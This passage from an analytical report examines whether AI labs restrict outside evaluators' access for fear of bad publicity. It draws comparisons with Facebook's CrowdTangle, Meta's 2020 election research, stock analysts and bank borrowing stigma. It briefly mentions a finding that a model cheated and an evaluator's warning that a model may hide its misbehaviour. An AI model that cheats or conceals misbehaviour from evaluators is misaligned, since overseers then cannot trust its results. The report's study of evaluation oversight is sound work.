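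The criticism probably contributed to the change, but Google had other reasons. It had agreed that summer to sign the European code of practice, and the research agreement built on two years of earlier work. Critics also attacked Google because a test had come too late, whereas the deterrence claim concerns publicity about bad results. Their criticism raised R, the harm to a lab from being seen to refuse, but did not change what Google stood to lose from a bad result. A harsh British report on Gemini might have made Google less willing to grant access.

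It took five months for the public to learn when the institute had received the model. Reporters had asked earlier and got no answer, though the government could have given one. In January, Narayan declined to say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had matched the access Google gave to Gemini 3. Narayan could have named the labs that gave access without revealing any results. When ministers won't say who has cooperated, a lab can refuse without much risk, and a lab that agrees gets credit only if it announces its cooperation itself.

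### American agreements and reports on Chinese models

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Labs often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not name any of the models.

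CAISI has been much more open about Chinese models. In its autumn 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download, it reported that AI agents built on the company's most secure model were 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. It also named the American models, which did better.

One explanation is that labs that share their models get private feedback, while results for other labs are published. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, doubts CAISI's independence, noting that it works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. However, labs can reasonably expect confidentiality when they share an unreleased model, whereas CAISI has no similar reason to keep its findings private when it downloads a company's model itself.

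American companies also release models that anyone can download, and CAISI used one of OpenAI's as a comparison in its DeepSeek evaluation, so being downloadable doesn't explain why CAISI chose Chinese models in particular. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had called for published evaluations of Chinese models. NIST also lists a clear view of "the state of international AI competition" among the purposes of its agreements with American labs. Security and trade policy therefore best explain which companies CAISI criticises in public, while confidentiality better explains its silence about the rest.

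Britain's AI Security Institute offers a partial comparison. It also named two downloadable Chinese models in October 2026, but it has published separate reports on named American models, including some it could test only with the lab's permission. A CAISI report devoted to the faults of a downloadable American model would be good evidence that ease of access matters more to CAISI than nationality.

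The five American agreements are weak evidence about how labs respond to publicity. If a lab expects CAISI to keep a bad result private, q in the inequality is close to zero, and the lab has little reason to fear bad press. A lab that shares a model without safeguards under those conditions may not share it with an evaluator who publishes.

### How the White House cut off British access

In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering ways to examine new models before release. Under one option that Hatheway describes, intelligence and security officials would oversee the review but might not be able to block a release. The order that followed in June kept federal review voluntary.

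Labs may have found it hard to refuse the government. In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

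Politico reported on September 24 that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them. The two labs had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days earlier. A senior official explained that "they're American companies", according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received them.

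The administration reversed its position within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites an October 11 report that American developers could again give Britain early access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days and conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will have access.

The institute lost access to new models from two leading labs two months after it published its finding about cheating in July, but press reports suggest that the publicity was not the cause. The administration asked both labs at once, gave a security reason and changed its mind without any change in what the institute published. Kelly describes the September launch as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The first remains unexplained, though it might also have fallen under the policy, which the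 official said applied to every new frontier model.

The labs seem to have followed a request that had no known legal force. A company that refuses the White House can lose government contracts and favourable rules, so R can be very large even when the law doesn't require a lab to comply. The British institute has no comparable power over American companies.

That imbalance may also affect how well labs keep their promises. When OpenAI announced its November pilots with evaluators, it cited commitments under a White House accord. The value of such commitments depends on whether the White House checks that labs keep them. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised the White House in 2023, most of the pressure on the company came from reporters and British politicians.

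### The European code and the bills in Congress

In the European Union, labs that sign the code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, are less free to refuse outside evaluation. They agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators for models that could pose large-scale risks, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the lab has searched for an evaluator without success.

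The code calls for "appropriate" access, which can mean current best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each. They suggest that best practice requires only black-box access and minimal information, which might suit a minor update. The state of the art would require grey-box access and substantial information, and would apply to a model with significantly greater abilities. The most innovative category would require white-box access. A lab that preferred to reveal little could therefore argue that the lowest level was appropriate for its model.

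Under the code, labs send a detailed report on each such model to the AI Office, the European Commission's regulator for these models. The report includes outside evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. The public is entitled only to a summary, which labs publish where it is needed to assess or reduce the risk and from which they may remove sensitive commercial information. The AI Act also lets the Commission demand access to a model, evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses.

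A lab covered by these rules cannot avoid a bad result by refusing all outside evaluators, but it still chooses which one to hire. A lab deterred by publicity is therefore more likely to choose lenient evaluators and narrow questions than to refuse access. A full report to the regulator limits the damage only if officials have the time and expertise to notice what the evaluator didn't ask.

Congress may go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers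 liable for harm their models unintentionally cause to others.

The deterrence claim assumes that a lab can refuse access, and mandatory access would remove that choice. Under a system of approvals, a bad result could also keep a product off the market even without publicity, so a lab would have more reason to hide problems from the evaluator. Inspectors would need the power to obtain documents and question staff, because access to the model alone would not reveal what the lab already knew.

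### Fear of headlines and fear of legal liability

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has shown that confidentiality has limits. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, and that Anthropic warned of significant costs and possible changes to its model design.

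A contract can stop an evaluator from publishing a report, but it generally cannot keep the report from a government investigator with a subpoena. In the invented example from the start of this report, access was worth $6 million to the lab under complete confidentiality, assuming secrecy did not reduce the benefit of testing. If there is a 20% chance that investigators later obtain any negative finding, and that adds $40 million to the lab's legal losses, the expected legal cost is 0.5 × 0.2 × $40 million = $4 million, and access is worth only $2 million. If the legal loss is $80 million instead, access is worth −$2 million, so the lab refuses even though no reporter would have seen the result.

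Publication can sometimes reduce this legal risk. A deception case is easier to make when a company's files contradict what it told customers, so a lab that discloses a fault and repairs it leaves investigators with less evidence. Investigators can also demand the lab's own test results, so outside testing matters only for the legal exposure it adds. But lawyers tend to worry about whatever is in writing, so a lab worried about liability would prefer a spoken briefing, or no test at all, unless the law protected what it volunteered, as some confidential safety-reporting schemes do. A lab worried about headlines would accept a frank written report if it stayed private.

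By that measure, the autumn's agreements suggest that liability was not the labs' overriding concern. OpenAI signed its pilots a month after the subpoenas became public, and Transluce's full findings for the Safety and Security Committee will be the kind of record investigators ask for. Anthropic kept METR's staff in its offices throughout October. Both companies may have judged that turning evaluators away during an investigation would look worse.

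Apollo's agreement, under which OpenAI may have to attest to employees' remarks before Apollo can publish them, could be harder to interpret. Investigators could later use a formal attestation against the company, so its lawyers might advise against giving one even when the information is true and the press would hardly notice. If OpenAI declines, readers may not learn whether it was worried about press coverage or the Federal Trade Commission.

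## Facebook's withdrawal of the CrowdTangle data tool

None of the evaluators in the four AI cases published against a lab's wishes, so those cases show little about how a company treats outsiders whose publications it cannot control. From 2016, Facebook gave journalists and researchers free use of CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking posts on its platforms, and had no say over what they published. It closed the tool in 2024, after their findings had repeatedly embarrassed the company.

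### What CrowdTangle showed

Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur created CrowdTangle in 2011 for publishers such as BuzzFeed and CNN (Kerr, 2024, *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry*). Facebook bought it in 2016 and renamed itself Meta in 2021. Users could track how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and rank them by engagement (the number of likes, comments, shares and other reactions). They could not see how many people had viewed a post unless it was a video.

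News publishers mostly used CrowdTangle to find popular stories. From 2018 the team aimed more broadly to make Facebook the most transparent social media company, according to *Testimony of Brandon Silverman*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee (Silverman, 2022). Fact-checkers used the tool to spot false stories early, and researchers used it to uncover Russian influence operations in Africa. In 2020 the team helped local election boards across the United States look for misleading voting information and get Facebook to take it down. Facebook therefore benefited from the access, because outsiders were finding problems on its platforms for free.

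### The daily lists

In 2020 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose began using CrowdTangle to post a daily list on Twitter of the ten links from American Facebook pages with the most engagement. Right-wing commentators usually dominated it. In the list for July 13, 2021, which Nieman Lab (2021) reproduces, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro had four of the ten places.

Facebook executives checked the lists and found them accurate, but argued in public that they were misleading because they measured engagement rather than reach, the number of people who see a post. For example, a news report seen by a million people gets 10,000 reactions if 1% react, while an angry opinion piece seen by 200,000 gets 20,000 if 10% react. The objection had some merit, since a Nieman Lab writer who studied 173 people's feeds found that mainstream publishers were the most seen, though partisan outlets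 also appeared.

Facebook could have settled the argument by publishing its figures on reach, and several executives proposed adding them to CrowdTangle. Silverman replied in an email that his team had already tried this and that false and misleading stories also topped the rankings by reach. He wrote that such a ranking "isn't a total win from a comms point of view".

### The breakup and the closure

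The lists contributed to a year-long dispute among executives, described in *Inside Facebook's Data Wars* (Roose, 2021). Some executives wanted to give outsiders as much data as possible, while others wanted Facebook to choose which data to publish in its own reports. In April 2021 Silverman told dozens of employees that the company was breaking up their team. He left that October. Facebook stopped accepting new CrowdTangle users and adding features to the tool, but existing users kept their access.

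In March 2024 Meta announced that it would close CrowdTangle on August 14, less than three months before the American presidential election. More than 50,000 people signed letters and petitions asking Meta to cancel or delay the closure, and the European Commission and members of Congress from both parties raised concerns, but Meta closed the tool as planned.

CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, is open only to researchers at academic or non-profit institutions, who have to apply. Journalists at commercial news organisations cannot use it, so Roose could not have compiled his lists with it. Nieman Lab's *A window into Facebook closes as Meta sets a date* (2024) reported complaints that researchers could not search by location or download data, even public posts by elected officials. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the library would contain "more comprehensive data than CrowdTangle",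 according to South China Morning Post's *‘Grave step backwards’: Meta shuts monitoring tool in election year*. Both Stone and the critics could be right, since Meta could add data while restricting who can see it and what they can do with it.

### Whether bad coverage was the cause

Two people who had run the project blamed the coverage. Brian Boland, the vice president who oversaw CrowdTangle until he left in 2020, told Roose that colleagues liked its transparency until it "created press cycles Facebook didn't like". Silverman testified that embarrassing stories gave "constant ammunition" to executives who already doubted the value of transparency. Both had left unhappy, and by 2022 Silverman was campaigning for laws that would force platforms to share data. But Gogarty and Webb (2021) point out in *Facebook grants transparency only to help its own image* that Roose had also spoken to more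 than a dozen current and former employees and seen internal emails. The emails were written during the dispute, so they don't depend on memory or later grievances.

Silverman is also more convincing because he did not blame the press for everything. He also mentioned conflicting legal requirements, competition for staff and money, and the lack of public credit for being open. He thought the most important factor was that a platform could share nothing and face few consequences. YouTube, TikTok, Telegram and Snapchat offered outsiders almost no data and avoided most of the criticism that Facebook received, and his colleagues often discussed whether Facebook should do the same. Anyone could see which platforms refused, but refusing does a company little harm unless somebody penalises it, so R in the earlier inequality was close to zero.

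Facebook's spokespeople disputed any connection between the embarrassing data and the breakup of the team, according to Pixel Envy's *Ben Smith Profiles CrowdTangle Founder Brandon Silverman*. When Meta closed the tool, it said it wanted to focus on the Content Library, which it had designed to meet new legal requirements and its own privacy standards. A spokesperson added that misinformation research that used CrowdTangle "may have caused confusion" because the tool did not measure reach.

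The legal requirements explain why Meta built a new tool, but not why it closed CrowdTangle, which journalists could have kept using. European law may have kept CrowdTangle open longer, since Meta reportedly waited to close it until the company thought it could comply without the tool. The complaint that CrowdTangle caused confusion was really about press coverage, and Meta could have addressed it by publishing figures on how many people saw each post.

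A better alternative explanation came from CrowdTangle's co-founder, Brandon Silverman, who said in March 2024 that Facebook was "moving out of news entirely" (Scire, 2024, *CrowdTangle co-founder Brandon Silverman says it’s time to force companies to share*). If Facebook no longer wants publishers' stories, it has little use for a tool that helps publishers and little reason to build another one for journalists.

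Bad coverage was probably the main cause of the breakup of CrowdTangle's team in 2021. It was a weaker and less direct cause of the tool's closure three years later, when the tool had no dedicated team and Facebook had lost interest in news. But breaking up the team made the closure much easier. The CrowdTangle case is stronger evidence that bad publicity discourages access than any of the AI cases, because insiders described executives connecting the bad press with the access and arguing about whether to reduce that access.

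### How far the case applies to AI evaluators

Like an AI lab, Facebook controlled the data and could withdraw access at any time. It also faced repeated embarrassment, as a lab does if evaluators criticise one model after another. Small losses can add up to more than access is worth. In the invented example from the start of the report, access was worth $6 million before any loss from publicity. If a company faces one embarrassing story a month and each costs it $1 million, it loses $12 million a year and access is worth −$6 million. It would then refuse access even if a visible refusal cost it $5 million.

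CrowdTangle's users had signed no testing agreement, and Facebook had no right to read their findings in advance, remove anything or delay publication while it fixed a problem. The AI evaluators in the earlier cases, by contrast, accepted at least some of these restrictions.

CrowdTangle also had many users, so closing Roose's account would not have stopped the lists. Any other user could have posted them. A company can cut off a single financial analyst who publishes an unfavourable rating, but Facebook had to restrict everyone. Individual journalists had little reason to hold back, because one person's restraint would not have saved the tool. METR, by contrast, negotiates its own access and could lose it, and it admitted that concern about future access affected how it wrote its report on the Hugging Face attack.

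The CrowdTangle case shows that publicity can lead a company to withdraw access when outsiders publish freely and the company loses almost nothing by refusing them. A lab has much less reason to withdraw access if it receives a draft of the findings, has time to fix the fault and has publicly promised to admit evaluators.

### Meta's partnership with academics in 2020

While its executives were arguing over CrowdTangle, Facebook was working with outsiders under an agreement much closer to an AI evaluator's. In spring 2020 it and a group of academics began studying how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's presidential election. Seventeen outside researchers took part, led by Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University. They and the company had agreed beforehand that they would publish whatever they found without its interference, according to the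 Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Facebook paid for the study, but the academics took no money from the company. They had the final say over the research design, the interpretation of the results and the framing of the papers.

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin, the project's independent observer, watched some 350 online meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He described what he saw to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics never had the raw data on individual users, which Meta would have given them only if they had become temporary employees. Meta's researchers ran the analyses, while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen. Meta could refuse requests on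 privacy or legal grounds. It let the academics test simple changes, such as showing posts in chronological order, but not invent new features that might reduce polarisation.

The data the academics could request depended partly on what they knew existed. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer more. One team asked for data on who followed whom and was told no. After the journal Science accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data, because another paper in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

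Science and Nature published the first four papers in July 2023. In the experiments, changing people's feeds for about three months changed what they saw but did not measurably shift their political attitudes. Many news outlets presented this in their headlines as good news for Meta. Meta's researchers had recommended finishing these papers first and had told Wagner they expected these papers to show the smallest effects. But experiments were the quickest to analyse, and the academics agreed to the order. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, issued a statement that Wagner thought went beyond the evidence. Meta had wanted to release it before the papers came out, but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected.

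Wagner considered the research rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think other companies and academics should copy the arrangement. He called the research "independence by permission", meaning that the academics were free only within limits that Meta had set. That judgement also applies to the embedded evaluators' contracts of 2026, which protect conclusions better than access to evidence.

The partnership shows why a company might let outside researchers publish freely even while bad press is making it regret offering an open tool. According to Wagner, Meta's researchers mainly wanted credibility with academics and policymakers, which a right to block papers would have undermined. Meta also faced less risk than it did with CrowdTangle, because it held the data and had some influence over the questions and the order of the papers, and its own researchers expected the first experiments to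 find modest effects. An AI lab in the same position could promise an evaluator complete freedom to publish and still be fairly safe from a damaging report.

It is harder to tell how Meta would have reacted to a damning result, because the early papers gave it little reason to regret the agreement. The later *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* also found that removing political advertisements from people's feeds for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout. Wagner expected some of the other papers to be less flattering.

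### Researchers' rights under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some of this access compulsory. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers use their public data, and officially vetted researchers can request non-public data. A platform that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta on April 30, 2024, about six weeks after Meta announced CrowdTangle's closure. One of its concerns was that outsiders would have no effective tool for following election debates in real time. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta had also failed to give researchers adequate access to public data (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). The procedures for requesting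 data appeared burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data (SCL, *European Commission finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025).

On November 30, 2026, the Commission accepted its first binding commitments from Meta under the Act, which covered only how users report illegal content and appeal moderation decisions. A spokesperson said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments in other areas. The missing election tool was still under investigation, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The newspaper's list of open issues did not include researchers' access to data, so the status of the 2025 finding is unclear.

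The Commission has made more progress with X, formerly Twitter. It fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Act, and in July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply with its transparency duties and give researchers access, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). In May 2026, the Commission brought platforms and national regulators together to prepare for the first requests from vetted researchers for non-public data.

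A legal right to access changes a company's incentives, because refusing can now cost it money. But Meta could still choose a tool that shut out journalists, and after more than two years on the case, regulators have not restored what CrowdTangle's users lost. That pace would be a serious problem for pre-deployment testing, because AI labs release new models within months. In the 13 months after the Commission's preliminary finding against Meta, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

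## Stock analysts who publish unfavourable ratings

"Sell-side" stock analysts work for brokerage firms, where they forecast companies' earnings and advise investors to buy, hold or sell the shares. Like CrowdTangle's users, they can publish criticism that the company cannot edit or delay. But they are exposed to retaliation, as AI evaluators are, because managers can stop returning the calls of an analyst who recommends selling and go on talking to the others. Thousands of analysts have covered thousands of companies, so researchers can look for retaliation statistically instead of relying on a handful of episodes.

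### What analysts get from managers

Brown, Call and colleagues (2013) surveyed 365 analysts and interviewed 18 of them for *Inside the “Black Box” of Sell-Side Financial Analysts*. Just over half spoke directly to the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company at least five times a year. 72% rated private communication with managers very useful for deciding on a recommendation, slightly fewer than said the same of their own earnings forecasts and their knowledge of the industry.

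Investors also reward brokers for arranging meetings with a company's managers, so an analyst who falls out with the company can lose revenue as well as information. One analyst told the researchers that a company had cancelled a tour of investor meetings immediately after he lowered its rating.

### Inferring access from accurate forecasts

Outsiders rarely see private conversations between managers and analysts, so two studies from 2006 looked for evidence of them in analysts' earnings forecasts. If managers tell one analyst more than they tell others, that analyst's forecasts should be closer to the earnings the company later reports.

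Chen and Matsumoto's *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (2006) compared analysts' accuracy, relative to their rivals, before and after the analysts issued a recommendation. The data covered roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006). Analysts who upgraded a company improved more than those who downgraded one. Another test, which measured how often analysts issued forecasts on their own instead of alongside others, gave a similar result.

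Any extra difficulty in predicting a troubled company affects all the analysts covering it, so it doesn't easily explain the result. A better alternative explanation is that an analyst who has told clients to sell may spend less time on the company afterwards. Managers could also have created the gap the study measured between the two groups by rewarding admirers, without doing anything to critics.

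Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts’ Access to Management*, examined which kinds of forecast bias benefit analysts by pleasing managers. Their main sample, from 1983 to mid-2000, had 228,904 observations, each covering one analyst's forecasts for one company in one year. They sorted these by whether the analyst's first and last forecasts of the year were above or below the actual earnings.

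Managers have reason to like forecasts that start too high and end too low. Companies usually let managers sell their own shares only after announcing results, when high forecasts for the coming year support the price. Just before the next results, low forecasts are easier for the company to beat.

Ke and Yu ranked the analysts covering each company by the accuracy of their last forecast and converted the rank into a score:

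score = 100 − 100 × (rank − 1) / (number of analysts − 1)

In a group of 21 analysts, about the average size in the sample, the most accurate analyst scores 100, the eleventh 50 and the last 0, so each place is worth 5 points. Analysts whose forecasts went from too high to too low scored about 6.5 points more than the rest, or a little over one place, after adjustments for experience, timing and other factors. The advantage was somewhat larger for companies whose executives sold a lot of shares and whose earnings were hard to predict.

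These analysts were also less likely to lose their jobs. Ke and Yu counted analysts as fired if they moved from a large broker to a small one or disappeared from the database, which happened to 15% of analysts a year. An analyst who showed the high-to-low pattern at an extra 25% of their companies was about 1 percentage point less likely to be counted as fired. Ke and Yu acknowledge that some of those who disappeared may have left for better jobs.

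Analysts who were too optimistic all year got no such benefit, and their forecasts were less accurate. Managers seem to have valued favourable judgements at particular moments more than constant praise. A lab might likewise care much more about what an evaluator publishes in the weeks around a launch than about a critical paper six months later.

One rival explanation is that analysts at investment banks flatter companies to win banking business and get information as a by-product. Ke and Yu tested this and found that the effects were no stronger at investment banks than at brokers with no banking business. The possibility that access came first is harder to rule out. If managers privately steer an analyst towards a figure the company can beat, the analyst's last forecast will be both slightly low and accurate, even if the analyst never tried to please anyone. Ke and Yu caution that the associations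 they found could have causes they did not consider.

### Regulation FD and the channels it left open

On October 23, 2000, Regulation Fair Disclosure, or Regulation FD, took effect in the United States. It bars public companies from giving selected people nonpublic information that is "material", meaning important enough to affect an investor's decision. Managers may still discuss less important matters privately with analysts they choose.

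Chen and Matsumoto found that favourable analysts had an advantage before the rule but not after it. They had only 20 months of data under the rule, against seven years before it, so they could have missed a smaller advantage that remained. The University of Washington concluded that the rule "may be marginally effective".

Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, looked for favouritism on earnings calls, where the rule still allowed it. On these calls, managers discuss their company's results and choose which analysts may ask questions. Everyone hears the answers, but an analyst who gets to ask can raise whatever their own research is missing. In transcripts from 2002 to 2005, analysts who rated a company more favourably were more likely to ask a question on its calls. Downgrading a company reduced participation only for analysts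 who were not prestigious.

Speaking on calls is a more direct measure of access than forecast accuracy, though a transcript shows only who spoke, not who tried to. One of the analysts Brown and colleagues interviewed never asked questions on calls, because "you've just shared it with all your competition". Flam, Green and colleagues (2023), who studied ethnic minority analysts, found evidence that participation depends on analysts' choices as well as managers'. *It's Showtime* (2015) found that analysts get to ask the first questions partly because they know the industry and partly because of their connections. Some analysts may go quiet after a downgrade because they have lost interest in the company, but if that were the whole explanation, prestigious analysts should have gone quiet too.

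Later research found the same favouritism in other countries. *Playing Favorites* gives the example of Sealed Air, a packaging company that 11 analysts covered in April 2007. Only a select few of them took part in its earnings call that month. The published version of the paper, *Casting Conference Calls*, found that companies that called disproportionately on optimistic analysts later had more disappointing earnings and corrected their accounts more often. Betting against these companies and on the others would have earned up to 18% a year more than the risk of those bets explained.

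That profit is hard to reconcile with the theory that outsiders treat silence as bad news. Anyone could have compared the questioners with their published ratings. If investors had done so and taken a line-up of friendly analysts as a warning, share prices would have fallen at once, leaving little to gain. Outsiders may similarly fail to notice when a lab replaces a critical evaluator with a gentler one, even if its system cards name both.

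Managers also kept talking to analysts privately after the rule took effect. By 2013 many companies followed their public earnings calls with private calls in which the finance chief answered each analyst's remaining questions. In the survey by Brown and colleagues, analysts rated private phone calls the most useful form of contact with managers. They said the calls gave them context and detail, not secrets they could trade on. One analyst described a four-hour session with an FBI profiler on how to tell when managers were lying or uncomfortable.

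Small details can be valuable to someone who already knows a company well. *Access to Management and the Informativeness of Analyst Research* (Green, Jame and colleagues, 2014) found that an analyst's change of recommendation moved a company's share price more if the company attended investor conferences hosted by the analyst's firm. The effect was strongest in the days after a conference, which suggests that the meetings themselves helped, although companies may also prefer to attend the conferences of better brokers.

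Regulation FD therefore limited what managers could give a favoured analyst, but they still had many other ways to show favour. Chen and Palmon point out that researchers can't easily isolate the regulation's effect in later years, because a legal settlement in 2003 also curbed analysts' conflicts of interest.

### Punishment and the fear of it

The studies describe two effects that could also occur in AI testing. Managers may punish critics after they publish, and analysts who expect this may hold back their criticism. Brown and colleagues asked about 180 analysts what would follow if they issued a recommendation well below the average of their peers:

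| Consequence for the analyst | Very likely | Very unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Clients find the analyst more credible | 27% | 9% |
| Loss of access to managers | 24% | 18% |
| Exclusion from questions on earnings calls | 15% | 41% |
| Damage to the employer's business with the company | 13% | 27% |
| Lower pay | 3% | 69% |

Analysts disagreed about the risk, and many thought bluntness was at least as likely to be rewarded as penalised. In interviews, though, they generally said that the threat of losing access significantly affected how they worked. They thought inexperienced analysts were the most exposed, because they were less able to produce research without managers' help. Only 11% of the analysts contacted completed the survey. The researchers contacted only people who had recently published, so they missed anyone who had already left the profession because of losing access.

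Analysts also seem to hold back unfavourable ratings. Conrad, Cornell and colleagues (2006), in *How Do Analyst Recommendations Respond to Major News?*, found that analysts were more likely to downgrade than upgrade a company after a large fall in its share price, but equally likely to do either after a large rise. They inferred that analysts are reluctant to downgrade. Some may wait for a fall because managers are then less likely to resent a downgrade. An evaluator might also find it easier to criticise a lab after a public incident.

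The rate of punishment among analysts who publish unfavourable ratings understates the risk, because those most likely to be punished hold back. Suppose 100 analysts all believe a company deserves a "sell" rating. Publishing it would earn each of them $20,000 worth of credibility, and access to the company's managers is worth $100,000, so an analyst will publish only if the chance of losing access is below 20%. If 50 well-known analysts face a 5% chance and 50 unknown ones face a 30% chance, only the well-known analysts publish, and two or three of them lose access. A researcher who counted punishments among published ratings would report a rate of about 5%, although the average risk across all 100 analysts was 17.5%.

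The AI evidence may have the same bias. Most of it concerns METR and Apollo, two of the best-known private evaluators, and Mayew's results suggest that prestige protects critics. A new evaluator with no reputation might lose access after a report that METR could publish safely. Even a prestigious evaluator can anticipate punishment, though, since METR has said that concern about future access affected its drafting decisions.

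The analyst studies also suggest better ways to look for both effects. To detect punishment, researchers could compare a critic's access to a model with other evaluators' access to the same model, since a rushed launch should affect them all. For example, METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning but Apollo could not, though a single difference like this could reflect the work each was doing. To detect anticipation, researchers could compare an evaluator's reports on labs whose permission it needs with its reports on models that anyone can download. If the results were similar, a consistently harsher tone in the reports on downloadable models would be a warning sign.

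In *Private Interaction Between Firm Management and Sell-Side Analysts*, Soltes (2014) used one large company's own records to study its contacts with analysts, which are normally hidden. A lab's private log of evaluators' requests and its answers would likewise show refusals that no system card mentions.

### When there are only a few evaluators

Analysts in Ke and Yu's sample covered about 14 companies on average. An analyst who loses access to one company still has access to the others, and can keep rating that company from its public accounts. METR's pilot on internal AI agents involved four labs. If one withdrew, METR would lose a quarter of that work and could not test that lab's unreleased models from public information.

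A lab would also lose more by shutting out a critic than an ordinary company does. A company that shuts out one of 21 analysts still has 20, and few outsiders will notice. A lab that shut out METR would have trouble finding an equally experienced replacement, and reporters might ask why METR had gone. Labs are therefore likely to punish critics less often than companies do, but each evaluator has more to fear from retaliation. There are too few cases to distinguish retaliation statistically from the effects of a busy month or a change of staff.

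Evaluators also gain less from being right. Companies report earnings every quarter, so an analyst who correctly gave an unfavourable rating can prove it within months. If an evaluator warns that a model may be hiding its misbehaviour and the lab retrains the model, nobody may ever learn how serious the danger was. The evaluator then gains less credibility than an analyst can expect from an unpopular rating, or gains it more slowly, but still risks losing access.

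A rule like Regulation FD would be harder to apply to labs. A company can comply with little effort by publishing what it told one analyst. If a lab had to offer every qualified evaluator the same access to an unreleased model, each one it admitted would add security risks and work for its engineers. Unless the rule also required the lab to admit someone, the easiest way to treat evaluators equally would be to refuse them all.

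## Banks whose emergency borrowing was made public

Facebook lost almost nothing by closing CrowdTangle, and companies lose little by ignoring critical analysts. Some banks, however, have turned down loans they needed for fear that people would find out, so their case better shows how strongly publicity can deter.

### Why borrowing looks like weakness

A sound bank can still run out of cash, because it lends most of its deposits for years while depositors can withdraw their money at any time. Public lenders, usually central banks, make emergency loans to such banks. But outsiders can't easily tell a sound bank that is short of cash from an insolvent one, so they may treat any emergency loan as a warning. Economists call banks' resulting reluctance to borrow "stigma".

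Suppose that of 100 banks, 80 are sound and have plenty of cash, 12 are sound but short of cash, and 8 are insolvent and short of cash. An investor who knows nothing about a particular bank puts the chance that it is insolvent at 8%. If all 20 banks that need cash borrow openly, the chance for any borrower is 40%. If half of the 12 sound ones raise money elsewhere instead, the chance for the remaining borrowers rises to 57%, and it rises further with each additional sound bank that stays away.

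Armantier and Holt (2024), in *Can Discount Window Stigma Be Cured?*, use a simple model of the decision. A bank that is short of cash borrows from the public lender if

θ(n) × k < c − d

where n is the number of banks borrowing, θ(n) is the chance that investors detect any one of them, k is what a bank loses if investors then abandon it, c is the cost of borrowing elsewhere and d is the cost of the public loan. Detection gets harder as more banks borrow. If the public loan saves $2 million and losing investors would cost $10 million, the bank borrows only if the chance of detection is below 20%. That chance might be 10% when 15 banks borrow and 50% when two do, so the same bank would borrow in a crowd but not on its own.

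### The lists of 1932

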